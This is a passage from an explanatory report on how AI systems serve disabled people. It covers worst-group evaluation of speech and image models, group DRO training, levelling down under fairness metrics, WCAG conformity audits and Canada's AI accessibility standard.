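The speakers who started with the worst results improved the most, and the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 49.5 points to 28.7. Despite this progress, almost a third of the characters were still wrong for the bottom group. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use such transcripts in practice, and it would be unwise to assume they could.

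Reusing training sentences in a test can also make the error rate look too low. When Nguyen and colleagues included all recordings, most of which repeated sentences from the training data, the error rate for the hardest group was only 16%. A developer could therefore report about half the error rate that these speakers would get when saying something new.

Several changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried made no difference to the overall score but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. The researchers noticed this only because they checked the hardest speakers separately.

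Fine-tuning doesn't always help the worst-served group most. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, Davudova and Gruia (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on recordings of stroke patients and healthy older adults. The word error rate fell by 71% for the patients and by 88% for the healthy speakers, so the ratio of the patients' error rate to the healthy speakers' more than doubled.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that its recordings had improved the accuracy of Microsoft's commercial speech service by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft also ran its standard tests to check that the new data didn't make recognition worse for typical speakers.

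Zoom reports the lowest published error rate on the project's data. *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future*, by the company's chief technology officer (Huang, 2026), gives 5.7% for Zoom's own system and between 12% and 22% for seven competing ones. Zoom ran this test itself and published one number for each system. Nearly a third of the speakers in Nguyen and colleagues' table were easy to recognise even without fine-tuning, so an average of 5.7% could still include people for whom the system hardly works.

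Another option is to tune a model to one person. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) did this for Paulo Condado, who has cerebral palsy and is generally hard for strangers to understand. They trained Whisper on a few hundred recordings of his speech, using consumer hardware. On 100 new recordings, their larger model's error rate fell from 30% to 12%. Condado then built a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice.

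*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber and Kernahan, 2026) gives an idea of how much recording this takes, based on one speaker. The error rate was 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings, 10.7% with 22.5 hours, and 9.7% with all of the roughly 100 hours available. Most people could stop long before 100 hours, but even an hour and a half of reading aloud is a lot to ask of somebody who finds speaking tiring.

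### Photographs by people who can't see them

Many blind people use apps that describe photographs, for example to find out what is in a tin or which medicine they are holding. The apps rely on vision-language models, which take an image and produce text. Blind users can't see whether the label is in the frame, in focus or facing the camera, so their photos are often much worse than those in standard image tests.

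*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an analysis by Davis and colleagues of 265 photographs of medicine packages, drawn from a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Only 46% were legible, so bad photographs were the majority. Researchers have often treated such photographs as edge cases by labelling them "other", leaving them out of the analysis or postponing them to future work.

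Leaving out illegible photographs can greatly change a result. Suppose a model names the medicine correctly in 95% of legible photographs and never in the others. It would score 95% on a test that excludes illegible photographs, but about 44% on all 265, because only 46% of them are legible (0.46 × 95%). Real models may do better by recognising a box from its colours or a few visible letters, but these cues may also lead them to guess wrongly.

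Much of the research tries to help blind people take better pictures. That is useful, but it resembles the medical model of disability because it tries to correct the photographer. Someone following the social model would ask for a system that can read a blurred label, or at least report that it can't.

### Errors that the user can't check

A wrong description of an object is more dangerous for a blind person than for a sighted one, because a blind person usually can't check it by looking. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, call this harm the "inability to verify" a system's output. They reviewed 76 publications, found 175 instances of harm and sorted them using an existing list of types, adding this one because the list had no place for it. The instances include hypothetical scenarios as well as disabled people's own accounts,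 and the review can't show how common any of the harms are.

People use an image describer because they cannot see the image, so they cannot check the description against it. Deaf people who rely on automatic captions likewise cannot check them against the audio. If the captioning system invents a plausible sentence, as Whisper sometimes does, nothing on the screen shows that no one said it.

An accuracy score doesn't measure this difference. If an app names 95% of products correctly and a sighted user notices nine out of ten of its mistakes, the app will mislead that user 0.5% of the time. It will mislead a blind user up to 5% of the time, or up to ten times as often.

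Blind people can check the app's answer by feeling the packaging, taking another photograph or asking somebody. A second photograph helps if the first was blurred, but it may not help if the model tends to confuse two similar boxes. Asking somebody works better, but it gives up some of the independence the app was supposed to provide. Tools that explain a model's answer often don't help, because many highlight part of the image.

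A better test would count wrong answers separately from admissions of failure. Simple accuracy scores "I can't read this label" and naming the wrong medicine as equally bad, even though the wrong name could lead to poisoning for someone who can't check it and the admission is only an inconvenience.

### Cars and robots in the street

A driverless car has to detect a pedestrian, predict where the person will go and respond safely. Detection is the easiest of these to test, but the test images must include people who use mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. A model could do well on these images and still miss a wheelchair user between two parked cars at dusk.

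*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) has since introduced an outdoor collection, in which volunteers used wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Its nine categories separate, for example, a person walking with a walker from one resting on it. Liu and colleagues tested seven detection models on the collection. It makes disaggregated evaluation possible for some mobility aids, but neither it nor the indoor collection has a category for people with guide dogs.

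Even a car that detects a wheelchair user may fail to predict what the person will do next. Wang and colleagues cite research in which algorithms had trouble predicting the paths of people with unusual posture or movement. They also mention simulations that Jutta Treviranus described in 2019. In these, driving software failed to recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians, even after training on data that included them. These results are reasons to test real vehicles, but they don't show how the cars now on the road behave.

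Sorting people by mobility aid may not be enough either. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) uses survey answers from 135 people who looked at photographs of sidewalk barriers and judged whether they could get past them with their own cane, walker, wheelchair or scooter. At least 80% of an aid's users agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of photograph and aid. A driverless taxi that chose a drop-off point suitable for "wheelchair users" could therefore still strand one of them. People might do better or worse on an actual sidewalk, though, than they judged from the photographs.

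Delivery robots can cause trouble on sidewalks without hitting anyone. In September 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several robots from the company Coco blocking a sidewalk (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). In *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, McClure (2026) complains more generally that the robots too often get the rules of the road or sidewalk wrong.

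A runner can step off the kerb to get past, but a wheelchair user might have to turn back and find a ramp, and a blind person might not know what was in the way or how far it extended. The worry is reasonable, though the Chicago video shows a blocked sidewalk, not an injured or stranded disabled person. A low crash rate for a whole fleet wouldn't rule out the problem either, because a blocked path isn't a crash.

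Speech recognition had a similar shortage of recordings until recently. When the Speech Accessibility Project began, the largest public database of atypical speech had recordings of 16 people, all with cerebral palsy. By January 2025 the project had about 1,500 participants, enough for researchers to compare conditions and levels of severity and to see which speakers were recognized less accurately after an update. Researchers could produce similar figures for street systems without the arguments about tone or pity that complicate tests of chatbots, because a detector either registers a person with a guide dog or doesn't. But they would first need recordings of enough people with guide dogs crossing the road.

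## Releasing a system only if it works for the worst-served group

Once a developer has separate results for people with slurred speech, guide dogs or blurred photographs, someone has to decide how to act on them. One proposal is to judge a system by a *worst-group metric*, the score of the group it serves worst, and to delay release until that score is high enough.

Supporters of worst-group metrics want a system released only if it works for the worst-served group because they think results shouldn't be averaged across users when the same people lose every time. A deaf man whose voice assistant never responds gains nothing from how well it works for his neighbours, but an average still offsets his loss against their gains.

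The average score over any mix of the groups also can't fall below the worst group's score, as long as each group does as well in use as it did in testing. This matters because a product's users may be a different mix from the people in the test set. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) similarly describes training for the worst group as training for every possible mixture of the groups at once.

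An average can also look good because badly served people have stopped using the system. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a system with two equally large groups of users, which its developer kept retraining on whoever stayed. Accuracy was high for both groups at first. Then, by chance, slightly more people left from one group, so the next version fitted that group slightly worse and more of its users left. After 500 rounds almost nobody in that group remained, and a test on the remaining users would have found little wrong.

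### How the average and the minimum can disagree

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of a system's users in three groups, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ its scores for those groups. Then:

- average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃
- worst-group score = min(s₁, s₂, s₃)
- deployment gate: release only if min(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≥ f, where f is a floor chosen in advance

A *gap metric* is the difference in score between groups, here the highest group score minus the lowest. The table shows these measures for two imaginary voice assistants, scored by the share of requests they carry out correctly.

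| | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Mild speech impairment | 8% | 90% | 91% |
| Severe speech impairment | 2% | 40% | 75% |
| **Average** | | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| **Worst group** | | 40% | 75% |
| **Gap** | | 58 points | 20 points |

Model A has the better average score, and Model B has the better worst-group score. If the minimum worst-group score were 70%, only Model B could be released. Over one million requests spread evenly among users, choosing B over A means 27,000 more failures for typical speakers and 7,800 fewer for people with speech impairments. Someone who wanted to minimize total failures would release A. A supporter of the minimum would answer that three more failures per hundred requests are a nuisance, but an assistant that fails 60 times per hundred is of little use.

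A developer could also take a middle position, keeping the average but counting each success for the last group several times. In this example, Model B scores higher if that multiple is above about 3.7, so the two sides disagree only if one of them would set it lower.

### Training for the worst group

A developer who sets a minimum standard for every group still needs a way to meet it. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead tries to minimise the highest average loss of any group, max(L₁, L₂, …), where L₁ is the average loss in the first group and so on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how to make this work for large neural networks.

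Their method gives every group a weight, and the weights always add up to one. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a training example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the pace, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

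Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. If all three weights change at once and η is 1, the new weights are 16%, 18% and 66%, so the model learns mostly from the third group. In practice, η is far smaller and the weights change gradually over thousands of steps. If the third group's loss falls below another group's, the weights start to move towards that other group.

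Group DRO hardly helped at first, because large networks can memorise their training data. Every group's training loss fell almost to zero, leaving no worst group to favour. On new photographs of celebrities' faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalising large parameter values, which kept the model from memorising everything, so training involved trade-offs between groups.

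"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" uses three datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In one, waterbirds nearly always appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In another, few of the blond people are men. In the third, the task is to tell whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" usually signal that they do. The models are long obsolete, but the results set the pattern for later work.

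| | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Faces | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by between 11 and 41 points, while average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5. A simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often, did nearly as well on the images. On the sentences, it lowered the worst group's accuracy to 64.8%, which was worse than with ordinary training, apparently because the model fitted the rarest group better and the others worse.

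These groups were combinations such as "waterbird on land", not kinds of people who use a product. In those images the bird is plainly visible, and the model only has to stop relying on the background. Some atypical users pose a harder problem because the information the model needs may be faint or missing. If the label it needs to read is outside the photograph, for example, reweighting can't recover it.

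### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, but few companies record which of their users are disabled. Hashimoto and colleagues had already proposed a version that doesn't need group labels. The developer chooses only α, the size of the smallest group to protect as a share of all users, such as 10%.

The method then minimises the loss under the worst of many reweightings of the training data. It allows any reweighting within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the original data, measured by the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the changes in weight. This limit is more than large enough to include putting all the weight on any one group with a share of at least α. So no such group can have a higher average loss than the quantity the developer is minimising, even though nobody knows who is in it.

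The method ignores every example with a loss below some threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, a user with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0, a user with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a user with a loss of 2.0 contributes 1.44.

The guarantee gets weaker as the groups get smaller. The permitted distance is 81 for a group of 10% and 9,801 for a group of 1%. For the 0.07% of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, it would be about two million. When the permitted distance is that large, the worst reweighting may consist mostly of cases where the system happened to do badly for people in groups it serves well.

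Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete tool trained on tweets in standard American English and African-American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets with its help, and used their feedback to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the tool rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The workers copied assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect, so this is fairly indirect evidence about real minority users.

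A more basic problem is that the method can't distinguish badly served people from bad data. Statisticians usually protect a model by throwing out extreme cases, but this method gives them more weight. A recording of severe dysarthria and a recording with the wrong transcript both produce a high loss, so training pushes the model to fit both. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves thought the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

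### What recent work finds about gains and costs

Newer studies also report large gains for the worst group, often with a rise in the average. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a person's likely income from census answers. They inferred the groups by clustering similar records, then used group DRO to train only 0.016% of the model's parameters. Across five benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%.

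Unlike an aggregate score, that mean gives each group equal weight regardless of its size, so it can rise while the average over all users falls.

The gains also depended on the worst group's initial accuracy. On income data from three US states, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan. In Massachusetts, where it was already 77.0%, the same training lowered it to 70.9% and reduced mean accuracy by three points. A developer who ran this training without checking each group afterwards could make the worst-served people worse off.

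A simulation in the same study suggests why such training can help. The model predicts each case from labelled examples, giving some more attention than others. The relevant examples were already available before the training, but for a typical member of a minority group, only 23% of the attention went to examples from that person's own group. After the training, 56% did.

In speech recognition, ordinary group DRO can favour the wrong groups. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained models on several languages at once. The usual loss for speech grows with the length of a recording, and Spanish had many long recordings, so the method gave Spanish extra weight although the models already recognised it well. Bartelds and colleagues made the recordings comparable in length and kept any one language from dominating the weights. This cut the error rate of the worst language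 by up to 47.1% and the average across languages by up to 32.9%. They didn't test impaired speech, but many people with dysarthria speak slowly, so the uncorrected method could weight speakers by how slowly they speak rather than by how badly the system recognises them.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training reached only 8% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO raised this to 56%, and average accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. Robust training that ignored the groups reached 3% on the worst group.

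A good result for the worst-served group may not hold if the group's makeup changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group of bird photographs, and worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most of the existing methods. A speech model could have a similar problem if its "impaired speech" group consists mainly of people with Parkinson's disease but most of its actual users have cerebral palsy.

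Many developers now improve a system by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining it. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested whether this helps the worst-served group on tasks such as spotting toxic comments. On one benchmark, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-served group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance from picking the best of 36. On another, a prompt raised the score for Amharic, the worst-served language, by 6.1 points, but the lowest score for any language rose by only 2.4 because German fell slightly and became the lowest.

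Four prompts clearly helped the group that had started out worst. When Marchenko and Somov ran them on two other models, none of the gains held up, and two of the prompts did significant harm. So a company that meets a release requirement for the worst-served group and then replaces the underlying model would have to test every group again.

### Rawls and the worst-off user

Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource to share out, and they take their rule for sharing it from the philosopher John Rawls. His "difference principle" permits social and economic inequality only where it benefits the worst-off. Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would guard against the worst outcome. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for applying the more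 general rule, *maximin*, to decision systems. A system satisfies maximin if no other available system would give the worst-off group a higher expected benefit.

Whether Rawls's difference principle applies to a single product is disputed. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, which people are born into and can't easily leave, whereas someone who dislikes a voice assistant can buy another or do without. The person a product serves worst may also be well off otherwise. A rich lawyer with a stammer may have more trouble with dictation software than a fluent cleaner on the minimum wage, but Rawls was concerned with people like the cleaner. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe the difference principle as maximin applied to one context, and think the right pattern of distribution depends on the context.

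However, some products come close to being basic institutions, such as software that offers the only way to claim a benefit. People also can't always switch to something better. None of the commercial speech recognisers that Alsayegh and Masood tested worked well for severe dysarthria. Rawls's argument therefore seems fairly strong for services that people can't avoid, or where every supplier fails the same people, but weak for the voice controls in a video game.

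Even some political philosophers object to maximin. Hashimoto and colleagues list several of their objections, including that it is extremely risk-averse, but do not try to settle the debate.

Another difficulty is that most theories of justice are about individuals, while worst-group metrics are about groups. Even the worst group's average can hide somebody who is worse off, as it did among Alsayegh and Masood's speakers with severe dysarthria. Hertweck and colleagues propose a more modest use for group metrics. No real system treats every individual as an ideal theory would, but the metrics can show whether its departures from the ideal affect some groups more than others.

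A deployment gate needs only a minimum level of performance for each group, which fits *sufficientarianism* better than maximin. Sufficientarianism holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level is acceptable, while maximin favors whichever option is best for the worst-off. A minimum is easier to enforce because an inspector can check it by testing one system. To check maximin, the inspector would have to know what other systems the developer could have built.

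### Levelling down

The best-known objection to group fairness metrics is that a system can score better on them by making people worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can flag more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but raises some false alarms. At some point, further false alarms do more harm than the extra detections justify. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, which means missing more of their cancers.

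With invented figures for the share of future cancers that the system catches, the steps look like this.

| | White patients | Black patients | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 70% |
| More Black patients flagged | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 80% |
| Fewer white patients flagged | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |

If 1,000 people in each group will develop cancer, the last step makes the system miss 100 more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients. Yet the resulting system scores best on the gap metric. A floor of 80% gives the developer no reason to take that step, because the system in the second row already meets the floor.

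Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in practice when they ran examples supplied with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results. This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate system that satisfies the fairness rule, and the way to equalise two groups with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both, upwards in one and downwards in the other. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so they don't show that one group has lost out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which supposedly fair constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

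As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", floors of the kind described here. Each group must reach a minimum rate, and a loss for one group is acceptable only if it is necessary to improve another's results. They concede that levelling up usually reduces overall accuracy more than levelling down to the same degree of equality. Levelling up can also cost money because of the extra scans.

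A minimum requirement for only one rate is easy to game. For example, a system that flags every patient catches 100% of cancers in every group but is useless. Marchenko and Somov therefore score each group on *balanced accuracy*, the mean of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, so that a model can't score well by flagging everyone.

### When a worst-group rule still permits waste

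Levelling down neither raises nor lowers a worst-group score. The last two rows of the cancer table have the same worst-group score, so that score alone gives no reason to prefer the system that catches 100 more cancers. An easy solution is to use the average to break ties.

Strict maximin would prefer a system that caught 80.1% of cancers in both groups to one that caught 80% in Black patients and 90% in white patients, even though it would miss 99 more cancers in white patients for each additional one it caught in Black patients. A fixed floor of 80% doesn't require this trade-off, because both systems meet it. But a floor can become just as demanding if the developer sets it slightly above what is possible for the hardest group, because release then has to wait for further work on that group that achieves little.

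The gate itself can also make some users worse off without directly helping the others. If a regulator had kept Model A off the market, the 98% of users with typical or mildly impaired speech would have lost a good product, and the rest would have gained nothing directly. A gate can even block the best system available for the people it is meant to protect. For example, the model that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned made far fewer errors than the original for the speakers whose speech was hardest to recognize, but it still got almost a third of their characters wrong. A gate that required an error rate of 15% or less would have blocked it and left those speakers with the original.

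The defence of such a rule is that blocking a system is temporary and pushes the developer to improve it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this as a possible justification and compare it with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state's courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. That worked as a protest because the county had an obvious way to end the inequality. Pressure on a developer likewise makes sense when the poor score comes from neglect, such as a lack of recordings, and more effort could raise it, but much less sense when nobody knows how to do better.

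### Gates in use today

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public example of a laboratory, regulator or standard that makes the release of an AI system depend on a minimum score for its worst-served group of users. The tests that can block an OpenAI release cover severe harms and bad behaviour, and its separate results for teenagers and people in crisis have no published pass mark for each group. Canada's accessibility standard for AI asks for disaggregated results, which such a rule would need, but doesn't set a minimum for them. The closest practice is in research. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, for example, selects the version of a model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, but even that version may perform very poorly for the worst-served group.

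A less strict rule would let a developer release an update only if no group did noticeably worse than before. This rule would have blocked the update in the first worked example, which raised the small group's failure rate from 40% to 50%, but allowed the speech model that Nguyen and colleagues improved. Microsoft ran this kind of check when it added the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings to its speech service, but it was checking whether typical speakers did worse.

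## Requiring conformity to an accessibility standard

A developer can't tell whether an update has left any group worse off without testing it with enough people from each group. An *accessibility standard* avoids much of this work, because an inspector can check many of its requirements by examining the product itself.

An inspector can check whether a button has a name that a screen reader can announce, and the result is the same whether the website has one blind visitor a year or ten thousand. A screen reader is software that reads a screen aloud or sends it to a Braille display. An inspector can also find out in minutes whether a page works without a mouse, while a test on 5,000 typical users might include nobody who controls a computer with a head switch. The inspection doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability, and a missing label fails it however well the website serves most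 users.

Standards also let developers read the requirements before they write any code, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after a system has shut somebody out.

Buyers may gain the most from a standard. A city that wants a chatbot usually can't inspect the model or run its own trials with deaf, blind and dyslexic residents, but it can name a standard in the contract and refuse to pay for a product that doesn't conform. Suppliers rarely build a separate version for each customer, so one large buyer's requirement can improve the product for everyone else. The main European standard, EN 301 549, began as a list of requirements for public purchasing.

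### How the web guidelines work

Most accessibility rules for software build on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. Version 2.1, from June 2018, has 78 "success criteria", each of which a page either meets or fails. Thirty are at Level A, the most basic, 20 are at Level AA and 28 are at Level AAA. For example, Level A sets no minimum contrast between text and background, while Level AA requires a ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and Level AAA requires 7 to 1.

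Laws and contracts usually specify Level AA, which requires a page to meet all 50 criteria at the two lower levels. The consortium advises against requiring Level AAA for whole websites because some content can't meet every criterion at that level.

Criterion 4.1.3, at Level AA, covers status messages. When a chatbot replies, a sighted user sees the reply at once, but a blind user's screen reader may stay silent because the keyboard focus is still in the text box. To meet the criterion, the developer must mark such messages in the code so that a screen reader can announce them without the user having to look for them. One way is to label the conversation as a log. But if the reply appears a few words at a time, the screen reader may read out fragments or keep interrupting itself, so a chatbot can meet the criterion and still be tiring to use.

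Criterion 1.1.1, at Level A, requires images to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. If the chatbot draws a chart of benefit rates, the text has to include the rates, and the word "chart" alone would not be enough. Software can detect missing text, but it generally can't tell when the text gives last year's rates.

EN 301 549 applies the WCAG 2.1 criteria at Levels A and AA to websites and adapts many of them to documents and other software. It also covers hardware and customer support. One need it describes is operating a product without speaking. A voice assistant that also accepts typed commands could meet that need without recognising dysarthric speech any better. This helps people who can type, but not those who rely on voice control because they can't type.

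### One audit, step by step

A *conformity audit* checks a product or process against a standard. Suppose a county hires a firm to check its 2,000 web pages and its chatbot for benefits questions against WCAG 2.1 at Level AA.

The auditors can't examine every page, so they choose a sample. Following the consortium's own method, they pick pages that represent each template and function, such as the home page, a form, the search results and the chatbot. They then add a tenth as many pages at random, so three if they picked 30, and enlarge the sample if the random pages contain new kinds of fault. They also include every page of any process they come across, because someone who gets stuck on the fourth page of a benefit application still can't apply.

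Software then scans the sample. It is good at finding pale grey text, images with no description and form fields with no label, but it can fully check only a minority of the criteria by itself.

Experts check the rest by hand. One tries to open the chatbot, ask a question and follow a link in the answer using only the keyboard. Another does the same with a screen reader. They also enlarge the text to see whether anything disappears, and compare each image with its description.

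The firm may then pay disabled people to try real tasks, such as finding out whether they qualify for help with rent. A tester with dyslexia might give up on a correct answer because it is 900 words long. That could be the audit's most useful finding, but it wouldn't change the verdict, because no Level AA criterion limits the length of an answer. The consortium's method recommends testing with disabled people but doesn't require it.

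The final report gives a result for each criterion and the location of each fault. Vendors often publish a similar document about their own products, called an "accessibility conformance report". *Title II Accessibility*, published by the company Accessibility.com, advises government lawyers to request one from each vendor and to combine automated scans with manual checks and screen reader tests. The manual checks matter partly because the vendor may have written the report itself. Even a clean report may not mean that disabled people can use the product.

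### Output that changes with every prompt

Sampling works for the county's website because the pages share templates. If the template has an unlabelled search box, all 2,000 pages have the same fault, and the auditors will find it on the first page they check.

A chatbot writes a new answer each time. Suppose 2% of its answers contain a fault, such as a table that a screen reader can't follow. A random sample of 33 answers would have a 51% chance of containing no faulty ones (0.98³³), and auditors would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer replaced the model a month later, the auditors would have to start again.

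The consortium dealt with a milder version of this problem on pages where readers post comments. Such a page can count as conforming if its owner monitors it and repairs or removes faulty content within two working days. A repair within two days is little help to a chatbot user, who needs the answer immediately.

Much of a chatbot is ordinary code, such as the question box, the send button and the conversation log, that doesn't change with the prompt. Critics of fixed standards are right about the answers, which do change, but the developer can pass every answer through fixed templates so that tables always have proper headings and no image appears without a description. An auditor can test those templates much as they would test a web page.

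At Level AA, WCAG hardly covers the content of the answers. The reading-level criterion, which calls for a simpler version of text that requires more than a lower secondary education, is at Level AAA. The response in *DisaBench* that had a blind cook touch the hot pan could meet all 78 criteria if its words were simple and its headings were in order.

### Canada's standard for AI

In December 2025 the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), a standard that tries to cover the content and the decisions as well as the interface. A committee wrote it, chaired by Jutta Treviranus, who described the simulations of driving software that failed to recognise wheelchair users. The committee accepted that precise, testable specifications best support compliance. But it thought that disabled people's needs vary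 so much that "[t]echnical precision would not address this diversity", and that AI changes too fast for a list of specifications to work. It therefore wrote mainly about processes and intended outcomes, and left more precise guidance for later.

The committee did keep a technical minimum in clause 10, which requires AI systems and their outputs to meet the relevant parts of EN 301 549. The tools that people use to build, run and oversee AI systems must meet them too, since a blind engineer or auditor may need those tools. The problem of sampling output that changes therefore remains, but the committee added other duties that don't depend on sampling.

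Clause 11.1 requires organisations to tune a system to perform "comparably" for disabled people and others in accuracy, reliability and robustness, and to report separate results for people with disabilities. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "comparably". Read strictly, the clause would rule out every speech recogniser that Alsayegh and Masood tested, because all of them did far worse for people with severe dysarthria. On a looser reading, a company could argue that trying was enough, because the clause refers to "efforts" to ensure equitable benefits.

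The duty to report separate results has a similar gap. It doesn't specify a breakdown by type of disability, so a company could arguably comply by publishing one figure for all disabled people, which would hide differences like those in *DisaBench*.

When an organisation weighs a system's risks against its benefits, clause 11.2.1 requires it to give priority to the risks for disabled people and forbids it to consider only the majority. A company choosing between the two imaginary voice assistants couldn't pick Model A just because its average is better. But it might still be able to choose Model A after considering the users with severe speech impairments, because the clause doesn't specify how much extra weight the risks to them must get.

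Clause 11.2.2 may matter more for very small groups. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, an organisation can't use a lack of numbers as a reason to delay preventing it, a rule similar to the precautionary principle in environmental law. If two deafblind patients told a hospital that its triage chatbot had given them dangerous advice, the clause would require the hospital to act, even though it could never recruit enough deafblind patients to calculate a reliable failure rate.

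Precaution can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. An app that describes photographs might misname a medicine, but withdrawing it would leave some blind people with no way to read the label by themselves. The clause doesn't have to lead to withdrawal, because the "effective measures" it calls for could be a warning or a better way of showing uncertainty.

### Why proportional data is not enough

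The standard's most distinctive idea is *statistical discrimination*, which it defines as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are outliers in the data. Proportional representation in the data doesn't remove this harm. (Economists usually use the term differently, for judging individuals by the average of a group they belong to, such as women or immigrants.)

Imagine a college that uses the time applicants take on a trial lesson to predict whether they will finish an online course. Of 10,000 past students, 1,000 were slow on the trial lesson for ordinary reasons, and 200 of those finished the course. Another 100 were slow because they used a screen reader, and 80 of those finished.

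| Data on slow students | Students | Finished | Predicted chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader users left out | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Screen reader users included in proportion | 1,100 | 280 | 25% |
| Screen reader users counted ten times | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

With fully proportional data, the model predicts a 25% chance for a screen reader user when the true figure is 80%. Counting those users ten times makes the prediction wrong for both groups. The college could get both right by recording who uses a screen reader, but then applicants would have to disclose a disability to the college deciding whether to admit them.

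The standard's definition also states that statistical reasoning is inaccurate or wrong for people who aren't statistically average, which is too strong. The fine-tuning by Nguyen and colleagues showed that statistical methods can serve atypical users better when developers collect the right data. However, some people will always be too unusual for developers to collect enough.

Clause 11.2.6 lets those people opt out of AI-assisted decisions. An organisation must get disabled people's informed consent before subjecting them to such decisions, and must offer an *equivalent alternative*, which is another way to get the same decision that is as available, timely, cheap and convenient. Clause 12.11 adds that a person who understands disabled people's needs must make, or at least supervise, the alternative decision. One of its examples is an exam that an AI system monitors by camera. The system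 may track eye movements, so a blind student must be free to ask for a human supervisor without penalty.

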